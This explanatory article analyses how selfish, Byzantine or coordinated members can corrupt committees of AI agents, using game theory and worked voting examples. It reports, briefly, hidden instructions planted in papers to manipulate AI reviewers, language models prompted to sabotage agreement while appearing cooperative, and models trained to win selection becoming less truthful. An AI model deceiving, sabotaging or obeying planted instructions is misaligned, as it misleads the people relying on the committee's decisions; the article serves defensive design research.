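# Selfish adversaries in committees of AI agents

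## What is a committee of AI agents, and how can a member be corrupted?

A committee of AI agents is a group of AI systems whose separate outputs are combined into one decision. The members are usually language models, sometimes from different developers and sometimes copies of a single model. Developers use committees to grade other models' answers, review papers, settle bets and work through medical cases, mostly in the hope that the other members will outweigh one member's mistake. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns the members' outputs into a decision. *Debate or Vote* (2025), which compares ways for language models to reach a joint answer, writes this rule as a function V: Y^N → Y, which takes N answers from the set Y of possible answers and returns one.

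A committee member may give a bad answer by mistake or because it benefits from doing so. A rule that copes well with mistakes may cope badly with deliberate bad answers.

### Voting, scoring and debating

The simplest committees vote. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and someone must later rule on whether it did. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gave that job to three language models from different developers. Each model read the same search results and answered YES or NO without seeing the other answers, and the majority answer became the panel's ruling. On 1,189 questions from markets that had already closed, the panel was right 82.93 percent of the time, compared with 82.42 percent for its best single member.

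Under *majority* rule, the option with more than half the votes wins. A *supermajority* rule requires a larger share, often two thirds, so it needs a fallback for when no option reaches it. On a panel of three, majority and two-thirds rules are the same because both require two votes. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how language models handle political information, combines the Yes/No verdicts of three judge models in this way.

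Other committees decide by combining their members' scores. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2025 conference with AI systems as both lead authors and reviewers. Three models rated each of 253 papers from 1 to 6, and the 79 papers with an average of 4.0 or more went on to the next stage. Some reviewers were much harsher than others. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. When scores are averaged, one generous reviewer can lift a paper over the threshold. Ratings of 3, 3 and 6 average 4.0, so the paper advances even though two of the three reviewers rated it below 4.0. The median of the same ratings is 3. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation by language models, uses the median of its three judges' scores to limit the effect of one unusually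 harsh or lenient judge, since the median is then still one of the other two scores.

A debating committee lets its members read one another's arguments before it decides. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes one with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as jurors in a robbery case. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, Claude argued for acquittal and Grok called itself "torn". After several rounds all three voted to acquit. (In the real case behind the exercise, a human judge had convicted.)

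Debates like this usually end in a vote, so there is still an aggregation rule, but the members' arguments can change each other's votes first. A member can therefore influence the result through its own vote and through its effect on other members' votes. The second kind of influence can be large even when no member is adversarial. When Kota let the same three models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers, accuracy fell to 76.11 percent. Kota attributes the drop to models that were confidently wrong and persuaded the others to abandon correct answers.

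### Payoffs and equilibrium

The members of these panels had nothing to gain. Game theory can describe a member that does. Its *payoff* is the quantity it tries to maximise, which might be money, a training reward, influence, or the success of an option it favours.

Suppose that two agents, A and B, each propose an answer, and the committee adopts the one stated with higher confidence. The agent whose answer is adopted gets 10 points. Both agents are equally sure of their answers, and each can either report its confidence truthfully or inflate it. An agent that inflates its confidence loses 2 points, the expected penalty for getting caught. If both state the same confidence, a coin toss decides, so each can expect 5 points before any penalty. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

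| | B reports truthfully | B inflates |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports truthfully** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A inflates** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

A *best response* is the action that gives a member its highest payoff, given what the others do. If B is truthful, A gets 8 by inflating and 5 by telling the truth. If B inflates, A gets 3 by inflating and 0 by telling the truth. So inflating is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no member can gain by changing only its own. The only equilibrium here is for both to inflate, which gives each member 3 points instead of the 5 each would get if both were truthful. The committee also does badly, because stated confidence no longer gives any information about which answer is better.

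If the penalty rises to 6, an agent that inflates against a truthful rival gets 4, when being truthful would have earned it 5. Against another inflator, it gets −1 by inflating and 0 by being truthful. Truthfulness is now the best response in both cases, so it becomes the equilibrium. The agents value points as much as before, but their behaviour changes once the penalty exceeds 5. A designer who controls the penalty can therefore determine whether they inflate or tell the truth.

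### Kinds of corrupted member

A *corrupted member* is any agent that does not behave as its committee's designer prescribed, for whatever reason. It helps to sort corrupted members by motive.

A *random fault* is an error that serves no goal and is independent of the other members' errors, as when one model misreads a date. Majority voting is good at correcting such errors. If three members are each right 82 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 91 percent of the time. Kota's three models were each right about 82 percent of the time, but the panel reached only 83 percent because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong in 77 percent of cases. A good share of the errors in real committees therefore serve no goal but are not independent, so they are not strictly random. The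 correlation should be stronger when a single model fills every seat. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical panel of this kind, built at Microsoft, in which one model plays five doctors, including a devil's advocate and one who watches costs. The doctors debate whether to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

A *coordinated adversary* is a single attacker who directs several corrupted members towards a common harmful goal. The attacker does not have to own the members. Bianchi and colleagues scanned the Agents4Science submissions for instructions aimed at the AI reviewers and found two papers containing attempts to manipulate them. All three reviewers read every paper, so a trick that worked on each of them would have given one author control of the whole panel.

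A *selfish member* deviates only when this raises its own payoff. For example, the owner of one member of a prediction-market panel might hold YES contracts in one market. That member has no reason to answer other questions incorrectly, but in its owner's market it votes YES whatever the evidence, unless it would lose more than it gains by doing so. An *honest member* follows the prescribed behaviour even when deviating would raise its payoff. The two can look identical for a long time, and a record of good answers on questions where neither had a stake does little to distinguish them. Much of the literature calls selfish members "rational", and there are several ways to model their information and goals.

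The broadest term is *Byzantine*. A Byzantine member may behave in any way, including the most damaging way, alone or with others, so the term covers accidents, sabotage and self-interest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) includes in its definition both agents that follow the protocol but answer wrongly through limited ability and agents that manipulate on purpose, and it assumes that the other members cannot tell the two apart. A guarantee against Byzantine members is attractive because it requires no assumptions about members' motives. However, it must hold in the worst case, even if the members actually present would never go that far.

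### The Byzantine generals problem

The word "Byzantine" comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), written to draw attention to a problem in computer reliability. Several generals surround a city and must agree, by messenger, on whether to attack or retreat. Some of them are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". The paper reduces the problem to a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

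With three generals and one traitor this is impossible. Say that Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases and so must act the same way in both. In the first case the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack, so Lieutenant 1 must always obey the commander's direct order. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander's direct order is to retreat. But then a traitorous commander can order one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat, and both loyal lieutenants will obey.

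More generally, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so fewer than one third of the generals can be traitors. If a procedure let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could use it to cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of m generals. The traitor would control only m of the 3m parts, which the procedure could handle. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so no such procedure exists.

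With four generals, the loyal ones can agree on an order even if one general is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If a lieutenant is the traitor, every loyal lieutenant still holds at least two true copies of the order, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants all hold the same three values and reach the same result.

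All this assumes that a sender can put anything in a message. If the generals sign their orders with unforgeable signatures, Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent a "retreat" from a loyal commander. Lamport and colleagues give a procedure for this case that works for any number of traitors.

The one-third bound matters less often for committees of AI agents than its fame suggests, because it arises from members who tell different things to different listeners. That cannot happen if a trusted program collects each vote once and counts it, as in Kota's panel. The question is then whether bad votes can change the result. Lamport and colleagues remark that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That is less reassuring when the question has a right answer. Kota's panel split two to one on 24 percent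 of its politics questions, and in each of them either member of the majority could have reversed the outcome alone.

The bound also assumes that loyal members carry out the procedure correctly. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had groups of small language models try to agree on a number within 50 rounds, stopping when two thirds voted to stop. With no Byzantine members, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and many of the others ran out of time. The rate was 67.4 percent for the larger of the two models and 15.8 percent for the smaller, so stronger models may well do better still. The bound is still used as a design rule. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) adopts it, with at least 3f + 1 members for f Byzantine ones, in a scheme for certifying that language models agree.

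### Where a selfish motive comes from

An AI agent counts as selfish if its outputs shift towards whatever raises some payoff, whether or not it has desires in the human sense.

The simplest way to corrupt a member is through an instruction from its owner. Berdoz and colleagues prompted their hostile members to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Those members were saboteurs with no stake in which number won, but an owner can just as easily write a private interest into a prompt. Some systems give owners a reason to do so, because the person who configures the model also has money in the system. GenLayer's *Validators and Validator Roles* describes one such design, in which participants called validators deposit tokens, connect a language model of their choice, vote on proposed transaction outcomes and earn rewards for participation and correctness.

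Training can produce the same thing without anyone asking for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained each model on the winners. In one version, which also trained the model to predict the customers' comments, the trained Llama's pitches beat the original model's about 56 percent of the time. The share that misrepresented the product rose slightly, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. Still, across sales, election and social-media tasks, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Being less truthful evidently helped the models get picked, which was what the training rewarded.

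A committee can create the motive itself if its rule rewards members for being chosen. Kota also tested a vote that gave more weight to more confident members, and it scored 83.43 percent, slightly better than plain majority. Members in that experiment gained nothing from sounding sure. If they were rewarded by how often their answer prevailed, they would be in the game shown in the table above, where inflating confidence is the best response whenever the penalty is too low. A developer can create the same pressure without explicit rewards, perhaps thinking of it as quality control, by repeatedly replacing whichever member the committee overrules most often.

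## How is a selfish member modelled?

To predict what a selfish member will do, a designer has to specify what the member wants, what it expects from the others and whether it might team up with some of them. Much of this work starts from the BAR (Byzantine, altruistic and rational) model. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) proposed the model for computer services that run on machines with many different owners.

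### The BAR model

The main example Aiyer and colleagues use is a backup service whose participants store copies of one another's files. They had in mind groups such as 30 co-workers or the 500 students in a dormitory. Each participant wants its own files kept safe but would rather not use its disk space and bandwidth for other participants' files.

The Byzantine model does not suit such a service. Its guarantees require a limit on the number of machines that deviate, and here every machine has a reason to deviate. A model in which all machines are selfish has a different weakness, since a single broken machine that follows no interest at all may disrupt a protocol that relies on incentives. The BAR model therefore allows for three types of member:

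- An *altruistic* member is what the previous section called an honest member.
- A *rational* member is a selfish member whose payoff function the designer knows. The function counts costs such as bandwidth as well as benefits such as safe storage.
- A *Byzantine* member may, as before, behave in any way. This type includes members that pursue a payoff the designer does not know.

Whether a member counts as selfish or Byzantine therefore depends partly on what the designer knows. An agent that shrewdly pursues a goal the designer did not foresee counts as Byzantine. Selfish members that collude also count as Byzantine, because Aiyer and colleagues assume that each selfish member acts alone.

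A selfish member does not know how many of the others are Byzantine or what they will do. Aiyer and colleagues assume that it expects the maximum possible number to be present and to act in whatever way hurts it most. They justify this by saying that the value of the service to each member far exceeds the effort of taking part, so no member will accept any extra risk of losing the service.

This pessimism helps to keep selfish members following the protocol. In the backup protocol, members take turns proposing commands, and a proposer needs replies from n − f − 1 members, where n is the size of the group and f the maximum number of Byzantine members. With eight members and at most two Byzantine ones, a proposer needs replies from five of the other seven. Suppose a selfish member could save bandwidth by not sending a message that one other member expects. The neglected member would then stop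 communicating with it, leaving six members that could reply to its proposals. Six replies would be enough, but the selfish member assumes that two of the six may be Byzantine and stay silent, which would leave it with four, one too few. It therefore sends the message.

### Resilience, immunity and robustness

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues also model coalitions of selfish members in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006). Their definitions apply to a strategy profile σ, which assigns a strategy to every member. In a committee, σ would be the behaviour the designer prescribes. Member i's expected payoff is u_i(σ) when everyone follows σ, and u_i(τ_C, σ) when the members of a group C switch to other strategies τ_C while everyone else stays with σ.

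A profile is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k members can deviate in a way that benefits any of them:

u_i(σ) ≥ u_i(τ_C, σ), for every C of at most k members, every τ_C and every i in C.

With k = 1 this is an ordinary equilibrium. A profile is *t-immune* if no group of up to t members can hurt anyone outside the group:

u_i(τ_T, σ) ≥ u_i(σ), for every T of at most t members, every τ_T and every i outside T.

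Resilience is about whether deviators gain, and immunity is about whether the others lose. A profile is *(k,t)-robust* if no coalition of up to k members can gain by deviating, whatever up to t other members do:

u_i(τ_T, σ) ≥ u_i(φ_C, τ_T, σ), for every T of at most t members, every C of at most k members outside T, all strategies τ_T and φ_C, and every i in C.

Taken literally, this inequality does not rule out the t members harming everyone else. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) therefore makes t-immunity an explicit part of robustness.

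A small voting game shows how the conditions differ. Five members decide a question by majority. The correct answer is YES, and the designer has told everyone to vote for the correct answer. A member's payoff depends on its own vote and on the result:

| | YES wins | NO wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Member votes YES** | 2 | 0 |
| **Member votes NO** | 1 | 3 |

If everyone votes YES, each member gets 2. If one or two members switch to NO, the result stays the same and they get only 1 each. If three switch, they change the result and get 3 each. Voting YES is therefore 2-resilient but not 3-resilient. It is also 2-immune but not 3-immune, because two NO votes leave the other three members with 2 each, while three NO votes leave the other two with 0.

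If one member is Byzantine and one is selfish, YES wins by three to two even if both vote NO. The selfish member would then get 1, so it does better by voting YES, and the profile is (1,1)-robust. But if two Byzantine members vote NO, a single selfish member decides the result, and it gets 3 by voting NO and only 2 by voting YES. The committee can therefore withstand two selfish members or two Byzantine ones, but not two Byzantine members and a selfish one. A designer who tests for selfish and Byzantine members separately would miss this failure.

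Some games are resilient without being immune at all. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a group of bargainers who each get 2 if all of them stay at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, but one irrational or faulty member can reduce everyone else's payoff to 0 by leaving. A committee that requires unanimity is in much the same position.

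### Must every member of a coalition gain?

Under the 2006 definition, resilience fails if a coalition can deviate in a way that benefits even one member, even if its partners lose. Other definitions, which go back to the game theorist Robert Aumann, consider only deviations from which every member of the coalition gains.

An example in *Gamu Blue* (Taweel, Yıldız and Küpçü, 2024) shows the difference. Three network nodes receive a message that at least one of them should forward. If any node forwards it, every node gets 2, but a node that forwards loses 1. If none does, all get 0. Suppose only A is assigned to forward, so A gets 1 and B and C get 2 each. If A and B swap roles, A gains 1 and B loses 1. Under the 2006 definition the arrangement is not 2-resilient, because A gains. If every member of the coalition has to gain, no joint deviation counts, because B and C already receive the maximum.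 *Gamu Blue* also considers the coalition's total payoff. The swap leaves the total for A and B at 3, so the pair gains nothing by that measure either.

Abraham and colleagues chose the stricter condition because one member might control the others by hijacking them, threatening them or offering them a share of the profit. The total is the natural measure when one owner runs several committee members and does not care which of them earns the money. The terms can be confusing because Abraham, Dolev and Halpern call the 2006 condition *strong* k-resilience and use plain "k-resilience" for the version in which everyone must gain.

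### BAR Nash equilibrium

Robust equilibria often do not exist. Halpern notes that one is certain to exist only when k = 1 and t = 0, which is ordinary equilibrium. *Asynchrony and Collusion in the N-party BAR Transfer Problem* (Vilaça, Denysyuk and Rodrigues, 2012) reports an earlier result that none exists, for k and t above zero, in games where communicating lowers a member's utility. Intuitively, a selfish member's strategy has to be its best reply to everything the Byzantine members might do, but no single strategy is best both when they might answer its messages, so that it should send them, and when they might ignore every message, so that it should send none.

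Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, propose a weaker condition. In a *BAR Nash equilibrium*, each selfish member i picks the strategy s_i that maximises its worst-case payoff,

min over s_F of u_i(s_F, s_i, s*),

where s_F is the joint strategy of the Byzantine members and s* is what everyone else does. The honest members follow the protocol, and the other selfish members play their part of the equilibrium. Unlike robustness, this condition ignores coalitions. It also requires a best reply only to the worst case, as in the original BAR model. The basic version further assumes that members know how many of them are Byzantine and how many are selfish.

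With this change, honest voting is a BAR Nash equilibrium in the five-member vote with two Byzantine members, although it is not (1,2)-robust. If a selfish member votes YES, the worst the Byzantine members can do is vote NO, but YES still wins and the selfish member gets 2. If it votes NO, the worst they can do is vote YES, which leaves it on the losing side with 1. It therefore votes YES, giving up the chance of 3 points only because it does not count on the Byzantine members to vote NO with it. In a committee that debates before voting, it may well know how the others are leaning, and then it has no reason to assume the worst.

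The advantage of the weaker condition is that every finite game has a BAR Nash equilibrium if members may randomise. Reynouard and colleagues give the example of employees who can connect to a slow server, worth 1, or a fast one, worth 2. The fast server crashes and is worth 0 if more than k people use it. A Byzantine employee can crash it by joining at the wrong moment, so no robust equilibrium exists. In the BAR Nash equilibrium, only k − f selfish employees use the fast server, which leaves room for all f Byzantine ones.

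Since designers seldom know the exact number of Byzantine members, Reynouard and colleagues also define two kinds of stable equilibrium. An equilibrium is *locally stable* if it survives small changes in the numbers of Byzantine and selfish members, and *globally stable* if it holds for all numbers up to some limit. Honest voting in the five-member game is globally stable up to two Byzantine members. With three, a selfish member that votes YES may get 0, while voting NO guarantees it at least 1. In a standard blockchain protocol that Reynouard and colleagues analyse, honest behaviour is at best an equilibrium for one exact number of Byzantine members, so adding or removing one Byzantine member breaks the equilibrium.

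### What the member wants

All of these definitions take the payoff function as given, and a model's predictions depend mostly on that function. Three common choices lead to very different behaviour.

In the backup service, a selfish member wants to save effort, so it deviates only by doing less work. It has no interest in corrupting anyone's files. For example, when a proposer is slow, the other members should pass on its command if they have received it and send a timeout notice if they have not. If the notice were shorter than the command, a selfish member could save bandwidth by pretending that the command had not arrived. Aiyer and colleagues make the notice as long as the longest possible command, so a member that cares about bandwidth gains nothing by lying.

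A member may instead want *a particular outcome*, like the owner of YES contracts in the previous section. Abraham and colleagues cite another example, from Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz. Several agents each hold a 0 or a 1 and want to know whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If one agent lies about its digit, the others get the wrong answer, but the liar can find the right one by reversing the result. An agent that only wants to know the answer gains nothing by lying, but if it also wants the others not to know, lying is its best choice. This small change in the payoff function makes an easy task impossible, even if a trusted third party collects the digits.

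The third possibility is a member that *profits when the protocol fails*. Del Pozzo, Bonomi and colleagues (2017), in *Building Regular Registers with Rational Malicious Servers and Anonymous Clients*, call such members "rational malicious". They consider servers that each store a copy of a value, which clients can read or overwrite. A malicious server gains G if it prevents a client from reading the correct value. It also wants to keep its access to the data, so it loses D if a client catches it and has it excluded. Let θ be the probability, in the server's estimation, that the client asking for the value can detect a lie. The expected payoff from lying is then

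(1 − θ)G − θD,

compared with 0 for answering truthfully. The server is therefore truthful if θ > G/(G + D). (This inequality appears the wrong way round in the paper, but the results that follow from it there use the correct direction.) If exclusion costs a server three times what a successful lie brings, a detection probability above one quarter is enough to keep it truthful.

Del Pozzo and colleagues raise θ by making the clients anonymous. The client that last wrote a value can recognise a false reply, but other clients often cannot. Writers also send dummy read requests, so a server cannot tell from the pattern of messages whether the writer is asking. Traditional Byzantine-tolerant storage needs at least 2f + 1 servers to cope with f faulty ones, and the designer has to know f. If D, the loss from exclusion, is large enough, this protocol works even when all servers but one are malicious,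 provided that they act independently. A server will still lie if its owner would sacrifice it for one well-timed lie, because its D is small and its G is large.

A remedy designed for one of these payoffs may do nothing against another. Longer timeout notices do not deter a saboteur, and the threat of exclusion does not deter a member that needs to win only one vote. Protocols such as TRAP reward a member for betraying its coalition, so their effect also depends on how much the member values the reward.

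### What if the payoffs are unknown?

A designer rarely knows what members want, so a model of them may rest on wrong assumptions. Azouvi and Hicks (2019), in *SoK*, a survey of game theory in cryptocurrency security, warn that an equilibrium may then mean little in practice. They give the example of a nursery that began fining parents for collecting their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later, and they did not return to their old habits when the nursery dropped the fine. People can also be less selfish than a model predicts. Halpern cites a study of the file-sharing network Gnutella, where sharing files had drawbacks and no obvious benefit. Almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, as expected, but the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

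A language model's payoff is hard to identify because its prompt may state one goal, its training may have rewarded another, and its owner may profit from a third. El and Zou's sales models were told in their prompts to be truthful, but they misrepresented products slightly more often after training, so inferring their payoff from the prompts would have given the wrong answer.

A language model also does not necessarily maximise anything consistently. This makes no difference if a committee is safe because its corrupted members are too few to change the result, but if it is safe because members gain nothing by deviating, they have to realise this. In the backup service, a member that overlooks that the two Byzantine members may stay silent will skip its message, harming itself and the others. Poor reasoning can therefore make a committee that relies on incentives less safe, even though it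 also makes the agents less capable opponents.

One response is to accept an approximate equilibrium. In an *ε-k-resilient* equilibrium, no member of a coalition of up to k can gain more than ε by deviating. Abraham and colleagues introduced it to allow for the small chance that someone breaks the cryptography in a protocol, and they suggest that members may not find it worthwhile to work out how to obtain such a small gain. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) relaxes immunity in a similar way, with a number r that is 0 in the ordinary case. The assumption that members will ignore small gains is reasonable for a person making a single decision, but less convincing for an agent in training, which may face the same decision thousands of times and can learn to take a small, steady gain without working out how.

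Approximation also does not help when the designer's estimate is far off. Abraham and colleagues describe a protocol for participants who must pool their pieces of a secret to learn it. Each round, they receive new pieces, which encode the real secret with probability α and a dummy otherwise. Nobody can tell which until the pieces are pooled. A participant that withholds its piece in a real round may learn the secret alone, but if it withholds in a dummy round, the others stop and nobody ever learns the secret. Suppose a participant assigns a value of 2 to everyone learning the secret, 0 to nobody learning it and 10 to learning it alone. Withholding is then worth an expected 10α, compared with 2 for cooperating, so α must be no more than 0.2. If learning the secret alone is really worth 20, withholding at α = 0.2 is worth an expected 4, and the protocol fails. *Utility dependence in correct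 and fair rational secret sharing* (2011) concerns an attack in this setting that a protocol can prevent only if the designer knows the parties' actual payoffs from the attack.

A larger group can make up for some of this ignorance. Abraham and colleagues have a protocol that works whatever the numbers are, as long as fewer than a third of the participants collude and nobody prefers not to learn the secret. Even if all the colluders lie, the other participants hold enough correct pieces to reconstruct the secret.

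Another response is to treat every member with unknown motives as Byzantine, as the BAR model does. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern calculate how many members a group needs if it has no trusted mediator and must reach the same result by talking among themselves. If nobody knows the others' payoffs, the group needs more than 3k + 3t members in general to cope with k selfish and t Byzantine ones, so each selfish member raises the requirement as much as a Byzantine one. If the payoffs are known and the group can punish deviators, more than 2k + 3t members are enough. For two selfish members and one Byzantine member, that means eight members instead of ten. When messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, the requirement without a mediator rises to more than 4(k + t), or thirteen in this case, and *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that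 no smaller number works in general. A committee whose votes go to a trusted counter avoids these particular requirements, but it still has to limit how many bad votes can affect the result.

Classifying members as Byzantine helps only if few members fall into that category. If one model fills every seat, a designer who misjudges the model's goals misjudges every member, and no limit on the number of Byzantine members will hold. Aiyer and colleagues gave selfish members their own category to avoid this problem. Abraham and colleagues mention the compromise of restricting unexpected payoffs to a fixed set and requiring protection only against those. For instance, the designer of a prediction-market panel could check its voting rule against members that want to save effort, members whose owners hold contracts on either side, and members that profit if the panel loses credibility.

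## How does selfish damage differ from random and coordinated faults?

A selfish member may make few deliberate errors, but it makes them on exactly the questions where it has something to gain. The committee's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the harm that member does.

### Nine voters

Suppose nine members vote on yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least five members are. Writing C(9,k) for the number of ways to choose which k of the nine are right, the probability is the sum of C(9,k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(9−k) for k from 5 to 9:

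0.066 + 0.176 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.134 = 0.980.

Pooling the votes cuts the error rate from 20 percent to 2 percent. The Condorcet jury theorem generalizes this result. Its two main conditions, according to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), are that voters are independent and better than chance.

Now replace two members with coin-flippers. Together they supply no right votes a quarter of the time, one right vote half the time and two a quarter of the time. The seven honest members must then supply five, four or three right votes, which they do with probability 0.852, 0.967 and 0.995. The committee is right with probability

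¼ × 0.852 + ½ × 0.967 + ¼ × 0.995 = 0.945.

If the two members always vote wrong instead, five of the other seven have to be right every time:

C(7,5) × 0.8^5 × 0.2^2 + C(7,6) × 0.8^6 × 0.2 + 0.8^7 = 0.275 + 0.367 + 0.210 = 0.852.

Finally, let the two be selfish members who share an interest in the wrong answer on a tenth of the questions. They vote wrong on those and are as reliable as anyone else on the rest. Overall accuracy is

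0.9 × 0.9804 + 0.1 × 0.8520 = 0.9676.

| Two of the nine members | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on the tenth with a shared interest |
|---|---|---|
| vote like the others | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| flip coins | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| always vote wrong | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| vote wrong only where they share an interest | 96.8% | 85.2% |

The selfish pair lowers overall accuracy less than the coin-flippers do. But on the questions the pair has a stake in, the committee errs 14.8 percent of the time, which is more than seven times its normal rate and as often as it would with two permanent saboteurs. Over 1,000 questions, the committee makes about 32 errors instead of 20, and 15 of the 32 fall on the 100 questions where the pair has a stake.

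The members' individual accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. Each selfish member is right on 72 percent of all questions, so it looks like a slightly weaker model. If the two members were instead weaker models, with independent errors and 72 percent accuracy on every kind of question, the committee would be right 97.3 percent of the time. That is only half a point better overall than with the selfish pair, but 12 points better on questions where the pair has a stake. To tell the two cases apart, a designer has to know which questions the members have a stake in and compare their accuracy on those with their accuracy on the rest.

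A selfish member whose owner holds YES contracts helps the committee when the true answer is YES. If two such members always vote YES, the committee needs only three right votes from the other seven, and accuracy rises to 99.5 percent. When the true answer is NO, accuracy falls to 85.2 percent. The damage is therefore a bias towards YES, which the designer can miss by averaging accuracy over YES and NO questions.

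### Blocs without communication

The two selfish members never exchanged a message. Each voted for its own gain, and their interests happened to coincide. If they had interests in different questions, each bad vote would be the only one on its question, and accuracy on those questions would be 94.4 percent.

At first, each additional member with the same interest does more damage than the last. Accuracy on the affected questions is 65.5 percent with three such members, 32.8 percent with four, and zero with five. The damage grows because a vote changes the result only when the other eight are evenly split. This happens 4.6 percent of the time if all eight are honest, and 11.5 percent of the time if one of them is already voting wrong.

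This also affects whether a selfish member gains by deviating. Suppose a wrong result is worth 10 points to each selfish member, and voting wrong on purpose carries an expected penalty of 0.5 points. A lone deviator raises the chance of a wrong result by 3.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.37 points, so it does better by voting honestly. If it expects the other selfish member to vote wrong, its wrong vote adds 9.2 percentage points, worth 0.92 points, so it does better by deviating. Both members voting honestly is an equilibrium, and so is both voting wrong. A penalty that deters one selfish member may therefore fail to deter two who each expect the other to vote wrong.

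Even if all nine members share the interest, overall accuracy is 88.2 percent, which is higher than any single honest member could achieve. However, the committee gets every question in the affected tenth wrong.

Unlike separate selfish members, a coordinated adversary can make a member vote wrong on questions in which that member has no interest. If two members with interests in different tenths of the questions act separately, they reduce accuracy to 94.4 percent on both tenths. An attacker who controls both members can cast two bad votes on each question in those tenths, which reduces accuracy there to 85.2 percent. When the members' interests coincide, as in the table, controlling them does no further damage on the affected questions.

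Language models can also form a bloc with no interest at all, because their errors tend to coincide, as they did in Kota's panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached a majority accuracy of about 94 percent. The real panel reached 72.0 percent, and its best single member 71.8 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between two members' errors, 0.391, into an effective number of independent votes:

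9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The pattern is similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Adding members does not remove errors of this kind. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models. In their simplest model, members have equal accuracy p above one half, and ρ is the correlation between their underlying judgements. However large the committee grows, its majority error does not fall below

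Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, which is close to the average they measured between open-weight models from different families, the floor is about 14 percent. Repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three such samples was hardly better than one.

The 98.0 percent in the nine-voter example is therefore optimistic for a real panel. But correlation can also limit the damage from a small selfish bloc. If the seven honest members were perfect copies of one another, they would always outvote the selfish pair. The committee would be right 80 percent of the time with or without the pair, because seven identical votes are no more accurate than one.

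A shared blind spot and a shared interest can produce the same wrong votes, but the blind spot should remain when members no longer have a stake in the outcome. A designer could therefore tell the two apart by varying the stake while keeping the question fixed, provided the members believe the stake is real.

### Is a separate model of selfishness needed?

A Byzantine guarantee already covers selfish members, because it holds whatever the corrupted members' motives are. As long as the seven honest members behave as described, two corrupted members cannot push the nine-voter committee below 85.2 percent on any group of questions. A designer who can accept that figure, and is sure that at most two members are corrupted, does not need to know their motives.

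Relying on self-interest for security may also be a mistake in itself. Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, argue this for systems that anyone can join under a cheap, anonymous identity, such as most cryptocurrencies. Suppose such a system is safe only because a certain attack would lose the attacker money. A newcomer can bet elsewhere that the system's currency will fall, then join and carry out the attack, taking a loss inside the system but making a larger profit outside it. The newcomer is maximising its wealth, but it looks Byzantine to a designer who counted only the payoffs inside the system. Ford and Böhme conclude that the system must withstand Byzantine behaviour anyway, so assuming self-interest adds nothing to its security.

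They present this as an informal sketch, and it has two further premises. Outsiders must be able to raise money on the scale of the system's total value, and the system must be vulnerable to the behaviour it assumes will not happen. Both are plausible for a panel that settles prediction markets, since its rulings determine payments on contracts that may be worth far more than the panel pays its members. Even a penalty that far exceeds a member's fee may be small compared with the value of the contracts the member's owner holds.

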